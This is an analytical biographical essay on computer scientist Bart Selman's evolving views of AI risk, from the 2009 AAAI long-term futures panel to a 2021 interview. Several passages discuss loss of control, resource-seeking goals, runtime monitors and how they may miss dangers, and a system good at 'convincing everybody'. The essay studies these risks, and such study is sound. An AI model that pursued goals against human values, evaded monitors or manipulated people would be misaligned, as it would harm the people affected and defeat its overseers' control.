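# Bart Selman's views on AI risk, from the 2009 Asilomar meeting to the 2023 pause letter

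## The 2008–09 panel on long-term AI futures

Bart Selman is a Dutch-American professor of computer science at Cornell University who has spoken publicly about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) since 2008. That year he began co-chairing a panel of AI researchers who generally thought it unlikely that people would lose control of intelligent machines. He later explained why opinion in his field had shifted, and in 2021 he gave a long interview about AI's benefits and dangers. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months.

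Selman's research is in automated reasoning. He studied physics at Delft, took his doctorate in computer science at Toronto in 1991 and worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories before moving to Cornell. Much of his work concerns satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Engineers can restate many practical tasks in this form, from checking a circuit design to planning a series of actions, so a better method for satisfiability helps with all of them. Selman and his colleagues developed WalkSAT, which starts from a random assignment, picks a constraint that the assignment violates, changes one variable in it and repeats until every constraint holds or time runs out. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the scientific society that set up the panel, lists him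 as its president from 2020 to 2022. Some sources give other dates, probably because each president also serves two years before as president-elect and two years after as past president.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual tasks, and a superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human intelligence. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design a better machine, which could then design a better one again. Human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later popularised the word "singularity" for the upheaval that would follow.

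Whether the upheaval would harm people depends partly on value alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue its goals in ways that fit human values. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrates the difficulty with harmless-sounding orders such as making paper clips or curing cancer. Whatever its goal, a system is more likely to achieve it if it stays in operation and acquires resources. If its designers leave some human value out of the goal, the best plan often pushes that value to an extreme. The most severe worry is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

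### The commission and the meeting

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was president of AAAI from 2007 to 2009, came up with the idea for the panel. AI was then beginning to be used in real-world applications. In *A Moment in Time for AI*, Horvitz (2024) recalls that he chose "AI in the Open World" as the theme of his presidency. He meant both that systems should work reliably outside the laboratory and that researchers should take responsibility for the systems' effects on society. He commissioned the panel to look into those effects and chaired it with Selman.

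AAAI asked the panel to consider the prospect that machines would match or surpass human abilities, to respond to concerns about loss of control, and to judge whether research guidelines or policies to constrain autonomous systems would be worthwhile. It named Good and Vinge as sources of these concerns. It also wanted a report on "the myths and potential realities" of public anxiety.

AAAI lists 25 panel members, including the two chairs. They included Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng, both known for machine learning, the roboticist Sebastian Thrun, and Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist. The panel worked in three subgroups. David McAllester chaired the subgroup on pace, concerns, control and guidelines, which considered the long-term fears. Milind Tambe's subgroup covered disruptive advances in the nearer term, and David Waltz's covered ethics and law. The panel held discussions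 by email and telephone for several months, then met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. AAAI names 19 of the 25 members as attending.

Wallach and Allen (2009) noted in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that nobody from machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral reasoning into machines, took part in the panel. They had just published a book on that subject, so they had a stake in the matter, but the observation is fair because the panel's agenda included behavioural rules for autonomous systems.

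### The interim report

The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, published the findings in August 2009 as an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. Most of it summarizes the views of the panel or its subgroups. The mood was optimistic, and panelists expected AI research to do great good in healthcare, transport, education, commerce and science.

McAllester's subgroup began with popular expectations of AI. It thought the public, futurists and science-fiction writers dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked the many practical questions raised by using AI. It treated the inventor Ray Kurzweil's utopian singularity and the robot rebellions in films as two versions of the same fear, that people would lose control of what they had built. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control.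 The group suggested telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

The same subgroup wanted more research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex computational systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. A test shows how a program behaved in the cases that someone tried, whereas a verifier tries to prove that the program will stay within stated limits in every case the proof covers. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, recalled that the panel had reviewed work on formal successors to Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, and he named theorem proving, decision theory and program verification as tools for this work. Verification is close to Selman's own field, since verifiers rely heavily on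 satisfiability solvers.

The panel was more specific about nearer-term matters. It recognised that AI could erode privacy but saw promise in using it to protect privacy too. It also saw promise in systems that could explain their reasoning and hand control back to a person smoothly. It worried that future viruses and worms might learn about a person or an organisation over a long period, reason about what they had learned, and then secretly do costly damage. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attack, but reported a shared sense that security researchers should start work before one occurred.

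Waltz's subgroup asked who would be liable when an autonomous system caused unforeseen harm, citing medical treatment and weapons targeting as examples of high-stakes decisions. It also discussed machines that simulate emotion, which might appear to care for someone while feeling nothing. The group thought ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars should help study the consequences.

### The comparison with 1975

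Scientists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different sources. In a letter published in July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues had called for a meeting and a voluntary moratorium on two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes these as putting resistance genes into bacteria that did not already carry that kind of resistance, and linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. Individual scientists, not governments, organised the meeting, which ran from 24 to 27 February 1975 according to Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. The participants agreed that each experiment's design had to include physical and biological containment, and they refined and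 partly lifted the moratorium, as *Trust in Science* describes. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) published the result that June in the four-page *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*.

Horvitz and Selman invoked the biologists' sense of social responsibility and hoped to produce a report as crisp and as readable for the public as the biologists' 1975 report. They admitted that they had picked Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place" for such a meeting.

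The chairs wrote that the symbolism stopped there. The biologists had faced fast-moving developments that needed urgent attention, and a moratorium had only recently come into force. AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its own researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. Some panelists thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts, stirred up by Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name. The chairs qualified this by noting that AI methods were improving, companies and agencies were adopting them faster, society was coming to rely on automation, and toolkits were spreading sophisticated techniques to developers far outside the research community.

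### What the panel's confidence rested on

The interim report contains very little evidence for "low likelihood". Horvitz and Selman cited no survey of researchers, gave no probability or time span, and offered no technical argument against Good's reasoning. They relayed the advice to share "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" with the public but did not explain that rationale.

The panel's closest thing to an argument against an intelligence explosion is the passage on slow progress, but the chairs wrote it to explain why AI in 2009 lacked the urgency of genetics in 1975. Slow progress is decent evidence that human-level machines are not close, but it bears much less on Good's hypothesis, which concerns what happens after machines can design better machines. Decades of slow work by human designers reveal little about how fast machine designers would go. The panel needed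 a separate argument to call an intelligence explosion unlikely.

Some panelists seem to have recognized the difficulty. They wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to separate its possible forms, and the chairs expected technical work to improve understanding of how likely such events were. This is hard to reconcile with advice to reassure the public straight away, as is the panel's treatment of malware. The panel could cite no recorded attack of that kind but still recommended preparing in advance, because the threat was easy to imagine. For loss of control it also recommended research, but alongside a campaign of reassurance.

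In the panel's defence, this was a short summary of work the chairs still described as unfinished, and people who foresaw a singularity had no measurements either. Research on verification would also be useful whether or not the radical scenarios were plausible.

The panel's members did not all agree, either. *The Singularity* (2009), a post of 31 July on the blog Computational Complexity by the theorist Lance Fortnow, records a conversation with McAllester, who chaired the subgroup that had examined the intelligence explosion. McAllester expected "the AI chain reaction", in which a computer repeatedly builds a better version of itself. He would not commit to a date, but he thought it could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. (Fortnow disagreed because he believed human thought goes beyond anything a machine can do.) Later summaries by panel members leave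 more room for such views than the interim report did. In a set of slides from 2015, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Grosz listed differences of opinion about loss of control among the matters the field had to face. Horvitz (2016), in a work of the same title, recorded "differences on concerns" about superintelligence as a finding of the panel. Unlike McAllester, who spoke in the summer of 2009, both wrote after machine learning had advanced rapidly, and hindsight may have coloured their accounts.

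The report is therefore limited evidence of Selman's own views. He put his name to it as co-chair, but the sentences on scepticism describe the panel, and the advice about low likelihood came from a subgroup. Neither chair said whether he agreed. The chairs did draw the contrast with 1975 themselves, and it fits Selman's later account in *Intelligence Explosion*, which describes the panel's mood as one of careful study with no great urgency to act.

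### Reception

The press covered the panel before its report came out. On 15 July 2009, Horvitz and Selman moderated a public briefing at a large AI conference in Pasadena. The programme, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists six speakers, including Tambe and Waltz but not McAllester. Ten days later, the *New York Times* published John Markoff's story "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", and *New Scientist* followed on 27 July, as AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* records.

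Markoff's headline suggested alarm, but much of his story concerned nearer-term dangers, such as criminals exploiting AI systems and self-driving cars taking people's jobs. Mitchell told Markoff the meeting had made him want to speak out about the vast amounts of personal data organisations were collecting. Fortnow thought the article read like bad science fiction. Another blogger, JGF (2009), in *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…*, first concluded from the article that the panel had set superhuman AI aside. Two weeks later, JGF read AAAI's terms of reference and found the official mission more ambitious than Markoff's account had suggested.

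More considered responses came in 2012, when the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted the report as Horvitz and Selman (2012), *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, with two commentaries. In the critical one, the machine-learning researcher Itamar Arel read the report as a reflection of the field's disappointment that no breakthrough had come, much the same diagnosis as the one above. He argued that a breakthrough might still arrive in the not so distant future, most likely from ideas in neuroscience, and gave deep learning, the technique behind most of the later advances, as an example. He concluded that researchers should assume human-level AI is plausible and ask how long people could control it and how to keep it from hostile hands. He warned that dismissing such scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Arel offered no more evidence on timing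 than the panel had, but his argument rests on the size of the stakes and holds even if the probability is modest.

Vinge wrote the other commentary, and it is surprisingly mild. He agreed with the panel about the value of better collaboration between people and machines, which he called the most important measure for a good outcome. He saw little need to "cry in the wilderness", since more and more people would join the effort, mostly for happy reasons. He did not comment on the panel's scepticism about the singularity, the idea he had done most to spread.

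### The missing final report and the hundred-year study

No final report seems to have appeared, although Markoff's article led readers to expect one in late 2009. The abstract of the 2012 reprint still described it as not yet issued, and as of 2026 AAAI's page on the panel has only the chairs' report and the slides from Pasadena. The reasoning behind "low likelihood" was therefore apparently never published in more detail. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) describes AAAI's next exercise of this kind, in which a presidential panel of 24 researchers worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, gathered views from the wider community as well as its own members, and did publish a full report, covering 17 topics.

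The 2008–09 panel led to the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford University. Horvitz had concluded that no single meeting could deal with many of the questions the panel raised, and in early 2014 he proposed a permanent programme to Stanford. AI100 has an endowment meant to last as long as the university does, a standing committee, and a new study panel every five years. In his founding memo, Horvitz treated loss of control as a more open question than the interim report had, asking whether such outcomes were possible and how they might come about. He also wrote that anxieties needed an answer "even if they are unwarranted".

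Veterans of the AAAI panel filled many of the seats at AI100. Barbara Grosz chaired its first standing committee, and Peter Stone led its first study panel, which included four other members of the 2008–09 group. Selman sat on neither body. In 2016 Stone's panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Sheila McIlraith, another member of the AAAI panel, now chairs the standing committee. The third report is much less reassuring. In a notice of 10 November that accompanies *Inside the AI Index* (2026), Stanford HAI said the report found a technology that "has outrun both expectations and governance".

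## Why Selman's assessment changed, 2014–2017

In a short talk called "Intelligence Explosion: Science or Fiction?", Selman explained why he and others had come to take AI risk more seriously. His slides are undated, but their title matches a session at a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015. The host was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that began working on large-scale risks from technology in 2014 and later published the pause letter. The programme in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) puts the session on Sunday 4 January and lists Selman, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk as speakers. Vinge joined the discussion panel. Selman and Horvitz both sat on the conference's scientific organising committee.

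Five years after the AAAI panel, Selman wrote, "a good fraction of AI researchers" felt differently, and progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

### Why progress had sped up

His main reason was that machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years of effort. Researchers already had good methods for planning, searching and reasoning, but these methods took a description of the world for granted. A planner can work out how to clear a table only if it has a list of the objects on the table and their positions, and for decades a person had to write that list. Selman's example was Stanley, the Stanford car that won a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005, which he described as driving around "blind". (This is a little harsh. Stanley had a camera that helped it choose its speed, but it found its way mainly with laser range-finders.)

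Once machines could recognise what was in front of them, decades of older work became useful. Selman pointed to RoboBrain, a project to build a shared store of knowledge for household robots. A robot would recognise from video what a person was doing, anticipate what the person would do next, and use existing planning methods to plan a sequence of hundreds of actions in response. If poor recognition had been holding back methods that already worked, the slow pace before 2009 was a poor guide to later progress.

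Perception had improved because of deep learning, which trains large networks of simple artificial neurons on examples. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman took this as support for the roboticist Hans Moravec's "hardware hypothesis", that weak computers had held AI back more than a shortage of ideas. In a May 2017 lecture, according to Universiteit Leiden's *Mobile phone in 2035 as powerful as our brains* (2017), he credited graphics processors, chips first designed for video games, with making it possible to train complex networks. He also compared the computing power of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, to that of a mouse brain. He predicted that by 2035 a phone would give its user access to computing power comparable to a human brain's.

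Besides hardware, networks needed people to label enormous numbers of images, because a machine has to learn how people categorize the world before it can be useful to them. Selman listed this human-generated data as a separate cause. He also listed large engineering teams, such as the one behind IBM's question-answering system Watson, and commercial interest from Google, Facebook and Baidu on a scale new to the field.

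Selman noted in passing that the field had not predicted the success of deep learning and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. This casts doubt on the panel's confidence in 2009, since experts who missed the most important advance of the next few years were not in a strong position to reassure anyone about the next few decades. But all the causes he gave concern how fast people were improving AI, and the pace of human progress, whether fast or slow, does not show how likely an intelligence explosion is.

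Selman thought that combining perception, learning, inference and planning would be a "game changer", but he did not know whether machines could grasp the deeper meaning of language or acquire common sense. He illustrated the difficulty with an example from Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI: "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." Grammatically, "it" could mean either the ball or the table. A reader picks the table because Styrofoam is light and breaks easily, but would pick the ball if the last word were "steel". Language models now handle such sentences easily, so at least one of these problems turned out to be less of an obstacle than it seemed.

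### Containment and safeguards

More researchers now saw human-level AI approaching, but Selman found no consensus on what to do about it. He gave two reasons why AI researchers could not simply follow the model of the biologists' 1975 meeting. Experiments with recombinant DNA had posed an immediate risk to researchers and the public, and physical containment, together with a ban on certain experiments, had largely dealt with that risk. AI techniques are harder to contain. Selman thought researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but face recognition already existed, and self-driving cars and automated trading need the same kind of autonomy as a drone.

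This is a good argument against banning techniques, but a weaker one against restricting particular activities. The biologists did something closer to the latter when they kept gene splicing but put conditions on experiments. Selman's own account of progress also suggests an activity that governments could restrict. If the best systems need vast computing power and corporate money, only a few organisations can build them, and outsiders can monitor them. The slides do not mention this possibility, which became important when the pause letter asked for a halt to the largest training runs.

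Selman preferred to have researchers agree on safeguards that would keep a system's behaviour within acceptable bounds. He linked this to Russell's idea of making AI friendly by design, and suggested two forms the safeguards could take. One was a provable constraint, a kind of verification that the AAAI panel had already wanted more research on. He thought the difficulty lay in characterising new or unpredictable environments. A proof about a self-driving car, for example, must rest on assumptions about roads, sensors and brakes. A car travelling at speed *v* needs a distance of about *v*²/(2*μg*) to stop, where *μ* measures the tyres' grip and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 metres per second, that is about 29 metres on a dry road (*μ* = 0.7) and about 204 metres on ice (*μ* = 0.1), so even a valid proof that assumes a dry road doesn't guarantee that the car will stop in time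 on ice.

The other form was a separate AI module that would "watch" over a system while it ran. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) proposed a similar process in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, which would continually compare a system's actions with its designers' intentions and step in or raise an alarm if the two diverged. A monitor is a useful complement to proof because it does not have to anticipate every situation. But it must detect danger in time, and an unfamiliar situation may cause errors in the monitor as well as in the system it supervises.

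### How Selman remembered the panel

In the slides, Selman also recalled that in 2009 warnings about risk had come from outside AI, and that the panel had considered them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". He returned to the subject in a Future of Life Institute (FLI) podcast interview, *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), saying that AI had still been a very academic discipline and that talking about what would happen if it worked "seemed premature and was premature at the time". He credited the change since then to Russell, to the physicist Max Tegmark of FLI, and to AI systems starting to work.

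Neither description matches the interim report. Horvitz and Selman passed on advice to tell the public that radical outcomes had a "low likelihood", which is a claim about whether those outcomes will happen. "Over-hyped" criticises the people giving the warnings, and "premature" is a judgement about timing. The difference affects how much Selman can have changed his mind. If the panel thought only that it was too early to worry, later progress removed the reason for waiting without proving anyone wrong. If it thought an intelligence explosion and loss of control were unlikely, anyone who shared that view and later took those dangers seriously had to revise it.

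The report supports the second reading better, since its scepticism about an intelligence explosion had no time limit. Its remarks on AI's disappointing pace give Selman's version some basis, but he was speaking twelve years later and remembered "about 30 or 40" researchers, where AAAI lists 25, so it is safer to rely on the written record. The 2021 remark is most useful as evidence about Selman himself, because it shows that he thought the panel's lack of urgency was justified, which the interim report did not show.

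Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher who helped organise the Puerto Rico conference, described a similar change when she spoke alongside Selman at a panel discussion, Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). She recalled that AI researchers had at first expected somebody else to think about the consequences while they worked on their theorems and experiments. By 2017 Selman was citing people outside the field. His abstract for the Leiden lecture, in Casimir Research School's *Ada Lovelace Distinguished Lecture Series*, mentions calls by Stephen Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates for careful thought about intelligent machines, and lists concerns about superhuman intelligence among the topics he would discuss.

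### A research question about superhuman AI

Musk gave FLI $10 million for safety research, which paid for 37 projects, including one of Selman's. *AI Researcher Bart Selman* (Kumar, 2016) lists a recommended amount of $24,950 for his project, on whether AI would keep accelerating once it reached human level, a question his slides had left open.

Selman planned to use computational complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Suppose a program has to try every combination of *n* true-or-false choices. There are 2ⁿ combinations, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time. If designing better AI is like this, each improvement will take much more work than the last, and an intelligence explosion may stall. Dietterich and Horvitz thought an explosion ran counter to what researchers understood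 about such limits, but they acknowledged that no formal work had explored the possibility in depth.

The limits may not settle the question, because they often describe the worst case. Problems that look hopeless in theory are often manageable in practice, as satisfiability researchers know. Selman told Kumar that the best reasoning programs of 25 years earlier could combine 200 or 300 facts, while current ones could combine millions. Machines were already far better than people in some areas of mathematics but poor at everyday reasoning. Selman expected the answer to vary between kinds of thinking, so he planned to study them separately.

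According to the project summary, AI researchers generally agreed that AI would reach human level on a range of cognitive tasks within one or two decades. That overstates the agreement. Horvitz and Dietterich, who was then president of AAAI, saw "surprisingly little progress" towards general intelligence and judged the risk of losing control to be very small and distant. Selman's own forecast was also more cautious than the summary. He thought machines would still lack much understanding in ten years, but would probably have a young adult's knowledge in twenty or thirty.

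### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

In August 2016 Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, funded mainly by a $5,555,550 grant from the Open Philanthropy Project. Selman and his Cornell colleague Joseph Halpern joined as co-principal investigators, and FLI later introduced Selman as a co-founder. The centre focused on value alignment. According to Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, its aim was to train systems to understand what a person really wants, so that they do not depend only on their initial programming. Russell proposed, for example, that robots learn about human decisions by watching people make them.

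Value alignment goes further than most of the safeguards in Selman's slides because it tries to give a system the right goals. A provable limit or a monitor restrains a system whatever its goals are. *Teaching human values to artificial intelligences* (Steele, 2016) quotes Selman as wanting robotic systems to "actually know about human ethics and human values". His example was whether a self-driving car should protect its owner at the expense of other drivers. People disagree about the answer, so knowing human values would not be enough to settle it.

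Selman's concern had grown since 2009, but he was optimistic about the project. He told Steele that if people structured machines' decisions properly, "the horrors we've seen in the movies won't happen". When Carmichael asked him for a doomsday scenario in *How UC Berkeley's New Center Could Prevent a Military A.I. Apocalypse*, he chose an arms race in autonomous weapons. He added that many researchers thought the risks of AI were manageable and the benefits would be tremendous.

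### The Asilomar AI Principles

FLI held its next conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. Selman was again one of the organisers, and he signed the 23 principles for AI research and policy that participants produced. The programme (Conn 2017, *Beneficial AI 2017*) also lists him in a discussion of whether self-improving AI would take off quickly, slowly or not at all, and on a nine-person panel about superintelligence.

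In February, Selman told Conn (2017, *Bart Selman Interview*) that there was much more agreement about AI safety than there had been in Puerto Rico. People who attend a conference on beneficial AI are more likely to agree about this than researchers in general. Selman also found one principle, against strong assumptions about upper limits on what AI could do, reasonable. AI had stalled before after exciting periods and might stall again, he said, but nobody should count on that. This view differs considerably from advising the public that radical outcomes are unlikely.

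Another principle called for efforts against catastrophic and existential risks "commensurate with their expected impact". Selman said that researchers disagreed about the size of the risk, but that he was "quite certain it's not zero" and that the impact could be very high. He argued that even a small probability of such great harm deserved serious work, though only from a "subcommunity" of researchers.

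Under this reasoning, the expected loss from a harm is its probability multiplied by its size. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people comes to eight million expected deaths, which would easily justify a research programme. But this method can justify almost anything. If the imagined harm is big enough, perhaps because it includes all future generations, even a minute probability produces an enormous expected loss, and nobody can reliably tell a chance of one in a million from one in a trillion. In an extreme case that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for a wallet, and handing it over has the higher expected value even if the promise is almost certainly false.

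Kevin Kelly (2017) made a related complaint in *Wired*, arguing that fears of a takeover by superhuman AI depended on five assumptions with no evidence behind them. He also wrote that all nine experts on a panel had agreed that superhuman AI was inevitable and not far away. He apparently meant the Asilomar panel, but Selman told Conn a few weeks after the panel that superhuman AI might be far off and that people might never reach it.

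"Not zero" is a poor answer to the objection, because very few risks are zero. Selman's own forecasts supported a better one. He expected machines to have an adult's knowledge within a few decades and did not yet know how to align them, so he did not need to rely on a minute probability. He was also asking for little, since funding a small group of researchers costs far less than handing a wallet to every stranger. Dietterich and Horvitz agreed that computer scientists should investigate loss of control even if the risk was very small, but they thought nearer problems such as software bugs and cyberattacks mattered more. Selman and Horvitz, the two former chairs, therefore both thought somebody should do the work. Selman's argument still depends on the work reducing the risk, and he gave no reason in the interview to think it would.

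### Limited machines and large benefits

Selman also worried about machines that were not intelligent enough. He told Conn that some AI scientists thought "dumb AI" might kill people before advanced AI did. Automated systems with no common sense were already trading shares and helping to decide on parole and mortgages. A self-driving car, for example, has no concept of driving. A pedestrian who sees one approaching without slowing may assume that it will brake at the last moment, as a human driver would, when the car has not detected anyone. Selman expected this danger to fade as machines became smarter. That seems too hopeful, because people may trust a better system more, check it less, and be caught off guard by its rarer mistakes.

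He thought researchers had a duty to speak up about such dangers because they understood the technical problems. At another conference, he had heard a speaker argue that the person who writes the code is often the only one who knows what is in it. This is less true of deep learning than of ordinary software, because even the programmer may not know what a network has learned.

Selman still did not want to halt AI. He hoped it would cure diseases, improve policymaking and take over work that people did not enjoy. He concluded, "It's not something we should stop. It's something we should embrace", provided that people did so thoughtfully. In his slides he had argued that restricting AI techniques would be difficult. He now argued that stopping AI would be wrong even if it were possible, because people would lose these benefits. The loss of these benefits is a strong reason not to give up AI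 altogether, but a much weaker reason not to delay it by a few months.

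## The 2021 interview on AI's benefits, dangers and governance

Selman was president of AAAI when the Future of Life Institute published Lucas Perry's podcast interview with him on 20 May 2021. He complained that AI's risks were getting far more attention than its benefits. He hoped for household robots that would help people live independently for longer, cheaper and more widely available healthcare, and better policymaking. He said people tend to argue about a policy in terms of one or two considerations, when most decisions involve ten or twenty that conflict, and that a machine could explore the trade-offs. He also thought the alignment problem was real, drawing his main evidence from a puzzle game.

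### Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player moves around a walled grid and has to get every box onto a marked square. The player can push a box but cannot pull it. A box in the top left corner of a room can never move again, because the player would have to stand to its left to push it right, or above it to push it down, and there are walls in both places. Unless the corner is a marked square, the puzzle is lost.

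Long puzzles are hard because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. In *A Novel Automated Curriculum Strategy to Solve Hard Sokoban Planning Instances* (2021), Feng, Gomes and Selman tested existing programs on a puzzle with a 210-step solution, starting them near the end and moving the start further back. A leading specialised solver took 3 minutes from 130 steps away, 22 minutes from 140 and 4 hours from 150. The paper estimated that the solver would need 682 days for the whole puzzle. A top general-purpose planner failed soon after 100 steps, which fits Selman's remark to Perry that traditional planners could manage about 100 pushes.

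Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding success, but a system that pushes boxes at random will never find a solution hundreds of steps long, so it never gets a reward. Feng, Gomes and Selman (2020), in *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem with a curriculum. They kept a hard puzzle's walls, removed all but two of the boxes and let the system practise. A neural network rated the possible pushes and estimated how many steps remained, and a search procedure tried out promising sequences. Each solution became training data. When the success rate stopped improving, they added more boxes.

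The system solved four of the six puzzles they chose, none of which the leading solvers had solved within the usual time limit. With a longer limit, one of those solvers also solved one of the four, much faster than the system had. The improved version in the 2021 paper solved 179 of 225 such puzzles.

Selman told Perry that the system could solve puzzles requiring 1,500 to 2,000 steps. Neither paper supports that figure if he meant pushes. The first gives "over two hundred actions" and the second several hundred steps, although its search allowed up to 2,000. He may have been counting the player's moves, including the walking between pushes. In *Left Heavy Tails and the Effectiveness of the Policy and Value Networks*, Feng, Gomes and Selman (2022) found that a plan is three to four times as long when counted in moves, so a 500-push solution would take about 1,500 to 2,000. On that reading,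 the advance was from about 100 pushes to several hundred, still a big step. His description of the system as "super human" is also doubtful. In *Solving Sokoban with Forward-backward Reinforcement Learning*, Shoham and Elidan (2021) thought people were still far better at the game than machines.

Selman was most surprised that the network had no general concept of a corner. A human player learns within a minute not to push boxes into corners, but he said the network avoided a particular corner only if a box had gotten stuck there before. His students doubted this until they ran experiments.

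The 2020 paper does not report those experiments, and its discussion of the corner suggests the opposite. Feng and colleagues use the corner as an example of knowledge that a network can learn from one puzzle and apply to others, and they say their method picks up such knowledge efficiently. They do report related weaknesses. The network's predictions got worse when they placed boxes in unfamiliar positions, and it became worse at easier versions of a puzzle as it mastered harder ones. In the 2022 paper, a later network ranked the correct move above moves that made the puzzle unsolvable in 93% of positions from its training puzzles, but in only 68% of those from the hardest puzzles. Many of those traps are subtler than a corner, so this is evidence of patchy knowledge in general and doesn't confirm Selman's story.

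Even if the story is accurate, it is only partly about value alignment. Perry suggested imagining that people found pushing boxes into corners morally abhorrent, and Selman agreed that this would illustrate the problem. The example shows that a system can score very well without learning something its designers consider obvious, so a high score is weak evidence that it has learned human values. But a network that pushes a box into a corner loses the puzzle and so fails at the task it was trained on, which more training should help fix. In the harder cases of misalignment, the system achieves its goal but harms something the goal left out, and more training may only make it better at doing so.

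Selman wanted researchers to find out what their networks had learned instead of looking only at test scores. This is at least partly possible. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) looked inside a different network and found an internal plan that predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. Feng and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that planning systems also have a safety advantage, because they produce an explicit list of actions that people can inspect and simulate before anyone carries it out.

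### Single objectives and whose values

Social media is a better example of a harmful objective. Selman described the algorithms as quite simple. They show a video to some users, then show it more widely if people watch it and less if they don't. The objective is to maximise time spent online, and false or divisive material can be very good at keeping people there. Selman thought that almost nobody had foreseen this, and that people didn't notice it for years because feeds were personalised and users couldn't see what others were seeing.

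He called this a value alignment problem between society and the companies. That is a fair description, but the problem was not that the algorithms failed to do what their designers intended. They did roughly what the companies wanted and made them money. Selman accepted that researchers could not fix the problem with a better algorithm and that governments would have to be involved. He feared the same would happen with AI more widely, as systems became so profitable that developers gave alignment less priority.

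One remedy he favoured was to give systems several objectives. A social network could, for example, maximise *a* × (time online) + *b* × (accuracy). But somebody still has to choose *a* and *b*, and people will disagree about how much accuracy matters.

Selman thought alignment researchers sometimes glossed over the question of whose values a system should follow. He believed some moral answers are clearly wrong and people can agree on certain basic values. But he kept being surprised by how many people, even within one country, rejected what he took to be universal truths. He hoped a very intelligent system could understand everyone's positions, explain them to one another and find common ground. He also wanted it to be good at "convincing everybody", which is a worrying ability in a system whose values might be wrong.

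### AGI and superintelligence

Selman expected AGI in 20 to 25 years, around 2041 to 2046, but stressed that he could not be certain. This was close to his earlier forecast for machines with a young adult's knowledge.

Selman thought that specialised systems would come first and then merge, until one system could do thousands of tasks. He considered AGI almost inevitable unless some part of human thought proved impossible to model, which he doubted. Many researchers had once thought artificial neurons far too simple to reproduce what real ones do, and deep learning had proved them wrong. He had learned never to say that deep learning could not do something, because it usually could a few years later.

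He was less sure that a superintelligence would surpass people in every respect. He expected it to beat anyone at chess, mathematics and many kinds of science, but compared it to a brilliant dinner guest who says remarkable things about some subjects and is ordinary on others. It might have nothing better to say than a person would about income inequality or the purpose of life.

Perry objected that a superintelligence might be able to run 10,000 simulated human minds inside its own. Human thinking would then be only part of what it could do, so it should outdo people in every area. Selman replied that one would still have to find the questions on which it did better than people. This doesn't really answer Perry, because such a system, if possible, could do at least as well as a large group of people on any subject. Selman's reply works better for questions like inequality, where people disagree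 partly about values and more intelligence may not produce an answer they all accept.

Who is right matters little for safety, though, because a system far better than people at planning and breaking into computer networks could be dangerous even if its conversation was dull.

### Superhuman mathematics

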